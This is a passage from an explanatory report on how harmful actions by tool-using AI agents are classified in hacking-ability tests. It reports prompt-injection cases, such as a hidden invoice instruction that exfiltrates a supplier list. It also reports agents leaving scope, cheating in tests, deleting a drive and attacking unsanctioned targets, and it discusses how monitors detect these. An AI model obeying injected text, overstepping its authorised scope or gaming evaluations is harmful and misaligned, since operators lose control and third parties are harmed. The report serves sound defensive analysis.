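# How misuse by tool-using AI agents is classified in tests of their hacking ability

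## AI agents, their tools and how their hacking ability is tested

An AI agent is a language model that repeatedly chooses an action on a computer, such as running a command, sending a web request or writing code, and sees the result before choosing the next. An agent that can find and fix a flaw in a program can often exploit one too, so AI developers and government institutes test how well agents carry out cyberattacks. They sort the results using threat taxonomies, which divide attacks by stage, technique, skill or attacker. Security specialists wrote most of these taxonomies with human attackers in mind.

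The same harmful action by an AI agent can have different causes, and existing classification schemes may not cover all of them. Suppose an agent sends a customer list to a stranger. Its user may have told it to, an outsider may have hidden an instruction in a document the agent was reading (prompt injection), or the user may have made a harmless but vague request and the agent picked the wrong recipient. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a project of AI safety institutes and government offices from several countries, tested these situations separately because a safe agent would respond differently to each. It would refuse the malicious user, ignore the hidden instruction, and ask about the vague request. An agent may also do harm when nobody has supplied the harmful idea. According to *Incident Report*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a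 government body that evaluates advanced models, agents under test there in July 2026 acted against real people and organisations without any instruction to do so.

### The loop and the scaffold

The clearest account of the loop comes from Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, which describes Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Other agents differ in detail, but the cycle is much the same:

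1. A person gives the agent a task. The program around the model joins the task to standing instructions, a list of available tools and a description of the working environment. The resulting text is the prompt.
2. The model processes the prompt, usually with some written reasoning, and produces either a final message or a tool call, which is a request for one action such as running a command.
3. If it is a tool call, the surrounding program carries out the action and adds the result to the end of the prompt.
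4. The model processes the longer prompt and produces the next tool call, or the final message that ends the loop.

One task can take hundreds of tool calls. When the accumulated text nears the limit of what the model can process at once, Codex replaces it with a shorter version and continues. The agent's trajectory is the full sequence of reasoning, tool calls and results, and any classification of what the agent did has to start from it.

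The model only produces text. The code and tools around it, which most testers call the scaffold and Bolin calls a harness, carry out any action on a real machine. The scaffold determines which tools exist, what the model can see of its earlier work and which actions go through. It therefore affects how an agent is kept within its scope, meaning the systems and kinds of action authorised by the operator (whoever sets the agent's task and limits). In Codex, some limits are sentences in the prompt, such as a list of folders the agent may change. Others are enforced by a sandbox, which restricts what commands can reach. The sandbox covers only the command tool that Codex supplies, so tools from other sources have to enforce their own limits. An agent can therefore go well outside its scope without breaking out of a sandbox.

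Scaffolds also change how much a model can do, for both attackers and testers. Anthropic, which studies malicious use of its own models, found that higher-risk actors differ from others in the scaffolds they build, which let a model link the stages of an attack with little human input. In testing, two developers' scores on the same exercise may not be comparable, because each developer chose its own tools and prompts. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, counts this lack of standardisation among the main weaknesses of agent tests.

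### Five kinds of test

The easiest test to run is a set of questions. *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (2025) used public question sets to measure theoretical knowledge of subjects such as vulnerability types and network forensics. These tests are easy to repeat, and their scores are easy to compare across models. But the scores can be inflated, because the questions may have been in the training data, and they stop being informative once every new model scores near the top. Most importantly, they measure only knowledge, and an agent may know what a flaw is without being able to find one in a running system.

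Capture-the-flag tasks, a format borrowed from human hacking contests, come closer. The solver has to exploit a weakness to retrieve a hidden piece of data, the flag, so it is usually clear whether an attempt succeeded. Amazon's team used forty of these tasks but scored only one response per task, so its test didn't measure something agents are good at, which is reading an error message and trying again. Scores have risen quickly in tests that let agents do this. Before April 2025, no model could complete the expert-level tasks in AISI's set. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. Still, each task tests one skill in isolation and includes an explicit goal that a real attacker would have to work out.

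The evaluation firm Irregular tests single skills and whole attacks in separate suites, which gives some evidence of how much testing skills in isolation overstates a model's ability. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's model solved 20 of 22 single-skill challenges at least once but averaged 59% on end-to-end scenarios. The gap is probably smaller than it looks, since "at least once" is a more generous way of counting than an average. Another suite asks for unknown flaws in real software and hardware. The model solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones, 39% of the hard ones and none of the elite ones. Difficulty labels are human guesses, so hard challenges can turn out easier than medium ones, as they did here.

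A cyber range is a simulated network in which an agent attempts an attack of many steps. Testers can record how far the agent gets as well as whether it finishes. AISI's range "The Last Ones" has 32 steps, from gathering information to taking over a company network, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it. Mythos Preview finished it in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview failed a second range built around industrial control systems, but it got stuck in the ordinary office-computer part, so the failure isn't evidence either way about its ability to attack industrial systems.

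A failed test also doesn't establish the limit of a model's ability, because the result depends on how much computing the tester allows. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes runs on The Last Ones with budgets of up to 100 million tokens, the small units of text that models process. AISI found that Mythos Preview's performance was still improving at that limit. A test report's claim that a model "cannot" do a task should therefore be taken to mean only that the model did not do it with the budget and scaffold used.

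The early ranges had no defenders, and agents were not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI's newest range, Zero Energy, is harder because it has automated protection on its machines and no deliberately planted way in. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, reported that GPT-6.2 Astra completed all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra completed all 11 of its runs that were not cut short, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol completed none. These results are strong evidence of autonomous ability against a hardened network, but weaker evidence about attacks on real companies. AISI itself gave the reasons, which appear in Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). No human or AI defender was responding to the intrusion, a set-up error gave the agents a better starting position than AISI intended, and AISI did not measure how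 much the models would help a human attacker.

In expert red-teaming, security professionals probe a model directly and follow up whatever looks promising. This can reveal behaviour that the designers of fixed tests did not anticipate, but the results depend on who did the probing, so they are hard to compare between models.

Controlled trials measure uplift, which is how much more a given attacker can do with an AI system than with only the other resources available. Meta's researchers ran an early trial for *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024) with 62 employees, half of them offensive security experts. Each spent an hour on a hacking challenge with a search engine, then an hour on a different challenge with both a search engine and an AI model. Because participants always used the model second, its effect is hard to separate from that of the first hour's practice.

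In a randomised trial for AISI, reported in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) divided 157 people of below-expert skill into groups with and without AI models. On the easiest complete attack, AI access raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 among more technical participants. Most of the estimates for complete attacks were not statistically significant. Almost nobody finished the harder attacks, with or without AI.

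That finding came from a trial that ran from September 2025 to January 2026 and was published in May. In June, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), from the same group, reported results from giving the same challenges to Claude Code, a commercial coding agent, running newer models. It solved each one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total, using prompts that contained no real security knowledge. The two results do not conflict, because the trial measured people who took advice from 2025 chatbots, while in the retest the human did little more than restart stalled processes. Once an agent can do the whole job, a novice's uplift is roughly the agent's success rate minus the novice's success rate without help. A slow, expensive trial with human subjects then adds less to what a capability test already measures, though it can still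 detect difficulty with installing the agent, getting past refusals and knowing what to ask for.

### Why testers remove the filters

Companies usually release their strongest models with cyber classifiers, filters that detect and block harmful cyber requests or actions. If a tester leaves these on, a failed run may mean either that the agent could not do the task or that something stopped it. The randomised trial had a similar problem. Half of the participants with AI access met refusals, and 40% of those had to follow up three or more times, so the trial measured the uplift from models that sometimes refused to help. AISI has the classifiers disabled to find the most a model can do. Disabling them also makes practical sense, because attackers sometimes get around filters, and anyone running an open-weight model, one whose files are free to download, can do without the developer's filters.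 Help Net Security reported that Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre expects open models to match the Astra models' hacking ability during 2027.

The drawback is that the score applies to a configuration the public cannot use. The Frontier Model Forum describes developers testing before adding any safeguards, after adding them, and again close to release. The difference between the first two results is an estimate of the safeguards' effect.

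AISI used to give agents internet access by default, because human attackers have it and agents need to download tools. But access also lets an agent look up a published solution or reach systems that belong to somebody else. Since the July incident, AISI has required testers to justify it. Agents in the Zero Energy runs had no internet access.

### Capability, propensity and misuse

Capability is what an agent can do when someone asks and nothing prevents it. Propensity is what it tends to do without being asked. Misuse is a person's deliberate use of an AI system to cause harm. One can easily be present without another. A model can be "dangerous without being misaligned", according to *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from the Washington think tank CSIS. For example, it may obediently help a criminal. It may also break its operator's rules while trying to finish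 a harmless job.

Capability, propensity and misuse each require different evidence. To measure capability, testers remove obstacles and push the agent to do as much as it can. To measure propensity, they should keep conditions ordinary and avoid suggesting the behaviour they are testing for. Misuse depends on what a person intended, which a test score can't establish.

A single test run often gives evidence of both an agent's capability and its propensity to misbehave. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes agents that, without being prompted to, took shortcuts in hacking tests by going outside the test's scope or breaking an explicit rule. According to The Decoder, the share of trajectories flagged by an automated monitor ranged from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. These figures are lower bounds, since the monitor misses some cases. More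 capable models did not cheat more often, which is decent evidence that propensity is separate from capability and depends partly on how a developer trains the model. Undetected cheating also distorts the capability score, because the agent appears to have a skill it never used.

A test designed to measure what a model tends to do gives clearer evidence. For example, in September 2026 AISI found that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks (tampering with software that other people rely on) in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

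### What a taxonomy has to do

A taxonomy serves three purposes in this field. One is to check that the tests cover the threats. Developers list the ways an attack could unfold and match each to an evaluation, and any without a match is a gap. For example, a taxonomy that includes evading detection shows that this skill went untested in cyber ranges where alarms had no consequences.

A taxonomy also gives analysts labels for counting and comparing incidents. Anthropic found that MITRE ATT&CK, the standard public database of attackers' aims and techniques, had no entry for an agent that runs a whole attack and decides for itself what to do next. Anthropic gave the maximum risk score of 100 to a spying campaign that it disrupted in November 2025, although the attackers used about as many techniques as medium-risk attackers do. They stood out because they used an agent to coordinate the work,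 which can't be seen from a count of techniques.

Finally, test results can trigger safeguards. OpenAI scaled up testing of its safeguards and security controls when it could not rule out that its Astra model, then unreleased, had reached "Critical", the company's label for a capability threshold that requires stronger protection.

Four criteria follow from these jobs. The first is that every case should fit a category, which the count of techniques did not achieve. The second is that when the same facts fit two categories, a rule should decide between them. The term "cheating" already has this problem. NIST, the US standards institute, defines it as solving a task in a way that subverts the validity of the measurement, while AISI's definition depends on scope and rules. An agent that attacks a forbidden machine and gains nothing has tried to cheat by AISI's definition, but it falls outside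 NIST's because it has solved nothing.

Two people should also label the same case the same way, but this is hard to check. Seah and colleagues calculated a discrepancy rate by dividing the number of tasks on which a human and a judging model disagreed about pass or fail by the number the human could label. This excludes the cases the human found too unclear to label, which are the ones a taxonomy most needs to handle. Two labellers can also agree on "fail" but disagree about what went wrong. The humans could see the models' verdicts, so the labels were not independent. Finer categories would make agreement even harder, so this criterion conflicts with the aim of giving every case a category.

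The label should affect how people respond to the misuse. If a person directed the attack, the developer can close that person's account. If the agent exceeded its scope while doing a legitimate task, closing the account doesn't fix the problem, and the operator has to tighten the sandbox, the instructions or the monitoring.

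## What counts as misuse when the agent itself acts

Writers on AI security use the word "misuse" for three kinds of event that call for different responses. A person may use an agent to do harm. In "tool misuse", an agent does harm with tools it is allowed to use, often because an outsider has manipulated it. An agent may also take a harmful action that nobody directed, which three US agencies named a "control incident" in October 2026. Misuse in the everyday sense requires a person who intends harm, and a control incident involves no such person, so counting them together mixes crimes with failures of the agent.

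### A person who means harm

The fullest official treatment of deliberate misuse is *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (NIST AI 800-1, 2025), a voluntary guide for developers from the U.S. AI Safety Institute, then part of NIST. It defines misuse risk as the risk that a model "will be deliberately misused to cause harm". The definition is circular, but the word "deliberately" excludes accidental harm, which the guide does not cover. Under this definition, nobody has misused an agent that wipes a database because it guessed wrong about which copy was live.

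The guide is a second draft, which NIST released after more than 70 experts commented on the first. Consultation closed on 15 March 2025, and Digital Policy Alert's tracker entry, *National Institute of Standards and Technology updated guidelines on managing misuse risk*, listed no final version as of December 2025.

An appendix applies the definition to hacking. Cyber misuse covers people using a model to assist with malicious operations or to automate them. An attack is therefore still misuse if the agent carries out every step, as long as a person started the agent for that purpose. Reports of "autonomous attacks" often don't distinguish how much the agent did alone from who directed it.

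The institute listed three ways a model could make existing attacks worse. Automation lets an attacker attempt more attacks with the same resources, attainment raises the chance that an attempt succeeds, and accessibility brings in people who could not have attacked before. In the draft's example of automation, a model takes over a task that fills 20% of an operation's time. Each attack then needs only 80% as long, so the attacker can attempt 1/0.8 = 1.25 times as many. The added risk is 0.25 times the harm that this type of attack already causes. The institute warned that the true effect could be smaller, because each extra target may be harder to break into, or larger, because attacks that need fewer resources may attract new attackers.

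This arithmetic scales up what human attackers already do and leaves out attacks that nobody intended. The guide's "threat profile" also leaves them out, since it consists of a malicious task, the people who might attempt it, how they would use the model and how harm would follow. An evaluator who works only from such profiles won't think to test whether an agent attacks a stranger's server while doing a legitimate task.

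Intent is also hard to detect. Someone who wants a phishing email can ask for help with an outreach email, and someone looking for a flaw to exploit can pose as the developer who wants to fix it. An attacker can split a job into requests that are harmful only in combination. The institute accepted that AI developers may be unable to block all such requests without also blocking legitimate work. A hired security tester and an attacker could leave nearly identical trajectories, differing only in whether the target's owner agreed.

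### Permitted tools, harmful results

OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of common software security risks, publishes a Top 10 for agentic applications. The second entry is "tool misuse and exploitation". Microsoft's *Addressing the OWASP Top 10 Risks in Agentic AI* defines this as misusing legitimate tools through unsafe chaining, ambiguous instructions or manipulated tool outputs. An example of unsafe chaining is an agent that uses one tool to read customer records and another to email them to anyone, though each tool may be safe on its own. *OWASP ASI02 Explained*, a guide to the entry by the security company Zealynx, also lists tools with more privilege than the task requires.

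Security companies describe the entry in ways that cover different cases. Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Agentic AI Top 10 Survival Guide* describes agents misusing tools through prompt manipulation or control of their privileges, which suggests an attacker. Microsoft's version includes ambiguous instructions, which can lead to misuse without an attacker. Adversa AI's *OWASP ASI02* describes such a case from December 2025, in which a developer asked Google's coding assistant to clear a project's cache and it deleted the whole drive. The assistant had permission to delete files, and nobody had tampered with it.

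Under the broader reading, the deleted drive is a case of tool misuse. It may also be a control incident, since the developer had not asked for anything like it. An analyst can reasonably record both, because "tool misuse" describes how the harm came about, through tools the agent was allowed to use, while "control incident" depends on who directed the action and what limits applied.

OWASP's own entries overlap as well. The first, "agent goal hijack", covers injected instructions or poisoned content that redirect the agent's aims. An agent that reads a poisoned document and then emails out a customer list fits both entries. This list, like most taxonomies of attacks on agents, is meant as a checklist for defenders, so the overlap does little harm there. But an analyst counting incidents would need a rule for choosing between the two.

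### Harm that nobody directed

On 16 October 2026 NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents. The agencies write "super intelligence", or SI, instead of AI because an executive order of 29 September required the change in federal documents. As MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’* explains, the new term covers the same technologies, so the guidance isn't limited to systems cleverer than people.

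The definitions in NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) are as follows, with "SI" left out:

- A control incident is an occurrence in which one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions". These actions must "compromise explicit or implicit policies, controls, or security measures", and the operator must have imposed those measures "to define the intended task scope or to ensure human oversight".
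- An action counts as "uninstructed" if the agent is "not directed to take the action by its operator or any adversarial source".
- A near-miss is an occurrence that did not become a control incident but "presented a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of doing so".

An action can be a control incident even if it causes no damage and affects no one outside the organisation. Mistakes and deliberate workarounds both count if they are significant and breach a limit, whatever the agent was trying to achieve. The agencies set no threshold for "significant". They ask each organisation to write its own severity criteria and leave a common scoring system to future work, so two laboratories could report different numbers of incidents from identical logs.

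The agencies also separate control incidents from cybersecurity incidents, which US law already defines. An incident is a cybersecurity incident if its target is a computer system or the information on it, and a control incident if its source is the AI system. A single event can be both, for example when an agent breaks into another company's server without being told to. An agent can also cause a control incident without hacking, for example by making a payment, contacting an outsider or operating machinery without permission.

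In a footnote, the agencies classify an agent's action as instructed if it results from a prompt injection or from a backdoor that someone intentionally planted in the model (a hidden behaviour that a particular input sets off). The action therefore can't be the primary cause of a control incident, even if the operator strongly objects to the result. If a model picks up a bad habit in training that nobody planned, actions that come from it are uninstructed, because the habit is not an intentionally planted backdoor.

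The argument for the exclusion is that the two kinds of case need different repairs, even though the operator has lost control of the agent in both. An injected instruction affects the agents that read it, and the operator can find the text, remove it and look for its author. If the behaviour came from training, every copy of the model may share it. Lawyers writing in the National Law Review summarise two of the practices for dealing with this possibility: investigators should check similar agents for the same failure, and if the incident happened during training, the developer should recover in a way that neither reinforces the behaviour nor makes it harder to detect next time. Neither practice would do much about an instruction hidden in an invoice. The argument applies less well to backdoors, since every copy of the model carries those too.

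### Permission and scope

Two of the three meanings depend on the agent's scope, which is narrower than its permissions. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*, an opinion piece, gives two examples. An operator can allow a research agent to inspect code but not to contact its maintainer, and can allow a purchasing agent to compare offers but not to place an order. In both cases the agent may well have all the access it would need to exceed its scope.

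Operators can narrow the gap, but not close it, by giving an agent only the access its task requires, known as least privilege. The agent can use the same email tool to send the report the operator wanted or a message nobody wanted. The key practices therefore include telling the agent in its instructions what the task covers and what is off limits. The Vanguard USA reports that the agencies also ask operators to define each agent's security boundaries and scope of action for detection, since a monitor can't flag a departure from limits that nobody wrote down.

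The agencies tell operators to expect agents to frequently find and exploit misconfigurations and weaknesses. If they do, an agent's ability to get into a system is weak evidence that the operator meant it to have access.

### Sorting a case

The definitions can form a short decision tree. It works best on one harmful action at a time, because actions in the same run may have different causes.

1. Who directed the action? If the person in charge of the agent ordered it and meant harm, the case is misuse. If that person ordered it without meaning harm, it is an ordinary human mistake. If an outsider directed it through a prompt injection or a planted backdoor, the outsider has misused the agent, and the agent's part in it is tool misuse if it acted through permitted tools. If nobody directed it, go to question 2.
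2. Was the action in scope? If so, the harm is an accident in the course of authorised work. If not, go to question 3.
3. Had the operator stated the limit? If so, a significant action is a control incident that breaches an explicit limit. If not, it is a control incident only if the task or its setting implied the limit, and the analyst should say how.

Suppose a fraudster tells an agent to steal a charity's donor records, and the agent chooses every step without the fraudster watching. Under Question 1, this is misuse, and the developer can respond by closing the fraudster's account.

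In another case, a firm's agent reads invoices and replies to suppliers. One invoice contains a hidden instruction to send the firm's supplier list to an unknown address, and the agent sends the list using its ordinary email tool. Whoever wrote the instruction directed the action, so the analyst stops at question 1 again. The firm has suffered an attack and a case of tool misuse, but not a control incident.

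Suppose a tester tells an agent to attack a practice network and to touch nothing else. The agent gets stuck and searches the file store of the tester's company for the answers. This is a control incident if the search counts as significant, because nobody directed the search, it was out of scope, and the tester had stated the limit. If the tester had only named the practice network as the target, the limit would have been implicit. If a firewall had stopped the agent before it reached the file store, the event would most naturally be a near-miss, though someone could argue that the attempt itself broke an explicit policy.

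Each action needs its own label because an agent can follow an instruction and then go beyond it. The invoice agent might send the supplier list as instructed, then delete the record of sending it without being told to. The fraudster's agent might also attack a second charity that the fraudster never mentioned. Read literally, the definition makes this second attack a control incident, because the agent exceeded its operator's limits, even though the operator is a criminal. The label is useful to the developer, even if it sounds absurd. The developer should still close the fraudster's account, but has also learned that the model expands its targets unprompted, which it might do for an honest customer too.

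### When nobody knows who directed the action

The tree begins with a fact that investigators may not have. An expert at BeyondTrust, which sells identity security, raised this objection in an article the company sponsored. According to Lebanon24's *تحذير أميركي.. ماذا لو خرج الذكاء الاصطناعي عن السيطرة؟*, which summarises the article in Arabic, the expert found the exclusion of injections and backdoors hard to apply because an agent's intent is usually unknown when an incident is discovered. The investigator has an identity, a set of permissions and a log of actions, so the first thing to establish is whose credentials the agent used. In the company's research, coding agents made about 1.28 million requests to run commands over four weeks in response to roughly 132,000 user requests, or nearly ten for each.

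BeyondTrust has a commercial interest in having identity checked first, but participants in a May 2026 NIST workshop described similar problems. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*, they were concerned that ordinary monitoring of networks, devices and accounts may miss prompt injections and unauthorised agent actions. Repeating the run may not help either, because an AI system can respond differently under similar conditions.

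Part of the objection fails because the October definition depends on whether someone directed the agent, not on what the agent intended. Direction can leave evidence, and if the operator kept the full trajectory, an investigator can search everything the agent read for an instruction that matches what it did. The key practices call for tamper-resistant logs detailed enough to reconstruct tool calls and reasoning, and for keeping a record of the actions that controls rejected. For a backdoor, the relevant evidence is in the model, which is one reason to preserve its weights, the numbers that training produces.

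This reply works for a laboratory that kept good records. Even there, failing to find an injection doesn't prove there wasn't one, and a well-hidden backdoor may never be found. It is sensible to allow "direction unknown" as a label and revise it later. Not knowing the direction does little harm in the first hours, when the operator has to stop the agent and revoke its credentials whatever the cause. It matters more if an organisation publishes a count of control incidents before it has looked for an attacker.

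### Whether the definition serves victims

In *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, Parnes (2026), an executive at the security company Mitiga, criticises the guidance for addressing the laboratories that run agents and neglecting the organisations that agents attack. Parnes also objects that the definition excludes injection and backdoor cases. Knowing that an agent was technically instructed does little to help a company that has lost its data to it.

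The agencies wrote for laboratories, and CISA described the main concern as unreleased agents with reduced safeguards and other high-risk systems that the public can't use. But a break-in is an incident even without the new category, because the older definition of a cybersecurity incident depends on what happened to the target. That definition applies whether a criminal, an injection or nobody directed the agent. Under the key practices, laboratories should also notify everyone whose systems an agent compromised, including those who were not its final target, and share timelines and transcripts with responders at the affected organizations.

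Parnes's argument about who holds the evidence is stronger. Without the laboratory's logs, a victim that finds an intruder on its network can't tell whether someone directed the agent, and the laboratory's commitment to share the logs under these practices is voluntary. Victims have no right to those records and no guidance for handling an attack by someone else's agent, and a broader definition of control incident wouldn't provide either. Some of the guidance may come from NIST, which is considering a document on misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*.

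### Limits that nobody stated

"Implicit" is the hardest word in the definition to apply. If an agent does something embarrassing, its operator can claim afterwards that it broke an implicit limit, and so blame the agent for what were really careless instructions. An operator who would rather not report anything can claim there was no such limit. Operators will be more tempted to make either claim if the National Law Review's lawyers are right that the definitions will shape contracts, insurance questionnaires and litigation.

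The NSA (2026), one of the agencies that published the joint definition, described control incidents differently in its press release, as involving significant actions "with real-world impacts that are outside of the user's intent". The joint definition refers to limits set by the operator, who may not be the user, and does not require an outside effect. The press release also leaves out the exception for attackers. The invoice agent's email was outside its user's intent, so it would be a control incident under the press release's wording but not under the joint definition. The joint definition is more precise, so it is the better one to apply.

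Implicit limits have to count because no operator can list everything an agent must not do. Counting only explicit limits would remove the dispute over implicit ones, but nothing an agent did would then count as an incident if its operator had written no rules. The developer who asked for an empty cache had no reason to add that the agent should leave the rest of the drive alone. A fair test for an implicit limit is whether a competent person with the same task and information would have known to stop or ask. Such a person would clearly have known not to delete the drive. It is harder to judge an agent that downloads a public tool during a security exercise whose instructions don't mention downloads, since competent testers do this all the time.

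Operators can reduce the number of disputed cases by writing down the scope before a run starts, and analysts can report breaches of stated and unstated limits separately. Under Eurasia Review's proposal for comparable incident records, each record would give the agent's assignment, the boundary it crossed and the evidence, so outsiders could see whether the boundary existed before the agent crossed it.

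## How an agent's actions are broken down and labelled

Analysts have to decide what counts as one action before they can ask who directed it and whether it was in scope. Copying a file is one entry in an agent's log. People would also call stealing a customer database one action, but it may take hundreds of entries. Small units are easy to label, but their labels give little information about purpose. Labelling a whole run as one unit can take purpose into account, but it doesn't show where in the run the harm happened.

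### From one call to several agents

The smallest unit in common use is the tool call, which consists of a tool's name and its arguments, details such as the file to open or the address to write to. Claire Lebarz, chief technology officer of the company Malt, told TechInformed that the danger usually lies in the arguments. An email to a colleague and an email to a stranger get the same label unless the label covers the recipient.

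Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used the company's model Claude to score 998,481 tool calls for risk and autonomy. Anthropic had to treat each call separately because it can't reliably tell which requests from its customers' own software belong to the same run. One of the riskiest groups of calls involved hidden code for stealing access keys. Anthropic believes many of the apparent data thefts were tests, but it could not confirm this from individual calls. In Claude Code, its own product, it can link requests and study whole sessions.

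A subtask is a group of tool calls with one intermediate aim, such as exporting a set of records. The 32 steps in The Last Ones, a cyber range from AISI, are subtasks. Logs record individual calls without marking subtasks, so the analyst usually has to infer where each subtask begins and ends.

The next larger unit is the trajectory. Annotators for *ATBench* (2026), a collection of agent runs for safety research, first label the whole trajectory safe or unsafe, then add finer labels. If several finer labels fit, they choose the one most central to the causal chain.

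Judging a whole run is much easier than finding the step that went wrong. *HINTBench* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 596 trajectories, averaging 24 steps, with no attacker present. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored about 80 out of 100 at telling unsafe runs from safe ones. Its score fell to 46 when it also had to locate the risky steps and name the broad type of failure, and to 36 when it had to name the exact subtype, even though an answer within three steps of the right one counted as correct. Real cases may be harder, since the benchmark includes only synthetic trajectories that all three human reviewers accepted.

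Researchers also disagree about which steps of an unsafe run to mark. *DreamGuard* (2026) marks the earliest action that would cause a concrete hazard and ignores actions that merely look unsafe. If the record doesn't show a clear boundary, the run keeps only its overall label. *Agent MechSuits* (2026) marks every step that directly carries out an attack and leaves preparatory steps unmarked, but warns that they may still be risky. Both rules suit a monitor that has to decide when to intervene, but they suit an investigator less well because most of the work in an attack is preparation, which neither rule marks.

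The largest unit is a set of linked trajectories from several agents. One agent might collect data, another compress it and a third send it, and each trajectory could look harmless by itself. To link them, an analyst needs something they share, often the customer's account. For example, TechInformed reports that Anthropic mapped the techniques of 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity. But grouping by account splits the work of an attacker with two accounts into two cases and combines a customer's unrelated projects into one.

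### NIST's two taxonomies of tools

In August 2025 NIST published two ways of sorting the tools that agents use, based on a workshop with about 140 experts. The first, in NIST's *Lessons Learned from the Consortium*, depends on what a tool lets the model do:

- **Perception** tools let it observe its environment, for example through an internal database or an internet search.
- **Reasoning** tools help it plan, analyse or manage resources. Examples are calculators, scratchpads and memory.
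- **Action** tools directly affect the environment. The seven types are authentication (such as logging in), computer use, running code, software extensions such as a calendar, physical extensions such as a robotic arm, contact with people and contact with other agents.

The second taxonomy covers what constrains the tool. It combines the tool's permissions with the trustworthiness of the environment, and NIST gives an example of an agent system for each combination:

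| Environment | Read only | Constrained write | Write |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted | Answering from a set of stored documents | Using one particular application | Coding in a trusted repository |
| Untrusted | Researching on the open internet | Using a browser | Using a whole computer |

"Write" here means any action that changes something. The environment matters because an agent that reads untrusted material may come across a prompt injection.

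These taxonomies are good for describing what an agent could do. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), an AISI study, sorted 177,436 public tools into perception, reasoning and action. Action tools rose from 27% to 65% of use between November 2024 and February 2026. Stein estimated use from downloads because the tool calls themselves were not visible. The increase came mainly from general-purpose tools, such as those that control a browser or a computer.

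A functional label is also least informative for general-purpose tools. An agent can use a code-running tool to search files, query a database or send a message, and all three would count as "running code". "Read only" can mislead too, because an agent with no power to change anything can still read private records. The workshop's participants proposed other ways to sort tools, including by how severe or reversible the effects are and how easily people can monitor them, and some suggested combining several. NIST pointed out that a tool's risk depends on how an organisation deploys it, so a label for the tool alone can't capture that risk.

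### A backup or a theft

Suppose an agent working on a public library's computers makes six tool calls. The table gives each call's NIST label and two explanations of its purpose.

| Call | Type and access | As a backup | As a theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| List files | Running code, read | See what needs saving | See what is worth taking |
| Read settings | Running code, read | Check what the backup should include | Learn where the records are |
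| Query the membership database | Perception, read | Export the records | Collect the records |
| Compress the results | Running code, write | Save space | Prepare the data for removal |
| Upload the file | Software extension, write | Store a copy off site | Take the data |
| Delete the temporary copy | Running code, write | Avoid leaving personal data around | Remove evidence |

In the first case, the librarian in charge of the records asked for the backup and the library owns the storage account, so the whole trajectory is authorised work. In the second, someone with a stolen staff password gave the agent the same instruction, and the backup went to their own storage account. This is misuse, even though every call has the same NIST label as in the first case. The only difference in the log might be the upload address, and an unfamiliar address is weak evidence of misuse if the library changed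 its storage provider last week.

An agent could also make the same six calls if the librarian had asked it only to count the members and it decided to make an off-site copy as a precaution. That would be a control incident if the action was significant. If a hidden instruction in the settings file had supplied the thief's address, the agent's part would be tool misuse.

Even with the theft established, the step-marking rules leave it unclear which step is the first hazard. It is the database query if the harm is a thief's agent reading private records, but the upload if the harm is the records leaving the library.

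The action labels do not record what the agent was supposed to do. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds this record as an "authorization contract", which contains the user's instruction, the criteria for completing the task and the actions that fall outside the authorisation. For the library, the instruction might be to back up the records to a named account, and sending them anywhere else would be unauthorised. A judge assesses completion and authorisation separately, so an agent that completes its task can still fail for exceeding its authorisation.

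The team based 286 tasks on 44 real cases and ran each with 24 combinations of model, scaffold and reasoning effort. The test environment left unauthorised actions technically possible. Agents exceeded their authorisation in 19.2% of the 6,864 runs. They did so about as often when the action caused no direct harm (20.8%) as when it did (17.9%), so an analyst who labelled only harmful outcomes would miss many breaches. Ordinary pressures in the task led to breaches more often (23.5%) than malicious instructions did (17.6%).

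But a contract of this kind works only if the user is honest, because the thief's own contract would authorise all six calls. An analyst therefore also has to check whether the person who gave the instruction had the right to give it, which can't be determined from a list of actions. *Agent Safety From Within* (2026) similarly defines unsafe tool use as a mismatch between an action and its tool, its authorisation or the source of the instruction, and the last two are not part of the call itself.

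Action labels are still useful evidence. If a librarian asks for a summary of the opening hours and the agent exports the membership database, the mismatch is obvious without investigation. A monitor also can't wait until the whole trajectory has been assessed, because the data has left by the fifth call. One option is for the agent to check with the user first. Zhang and colleagues found that agents that consulted the user before completing the task exceeded their authorisation in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for agents that didn't. This is only a correlation, and it may arise because more cautious agents ask more questions.

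### Classifying attacks by cause

Two reviews from 2026 classify attacks on agents partly by how the attacker gained influence, which a list of actions doesn't show. Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues (2026), in *Agents of Chaos*, extracted 284 distinct attacks from 98 sources and put each into one of eight classes according to its decisive cause:

| Class | Decisive cause | Attacks |
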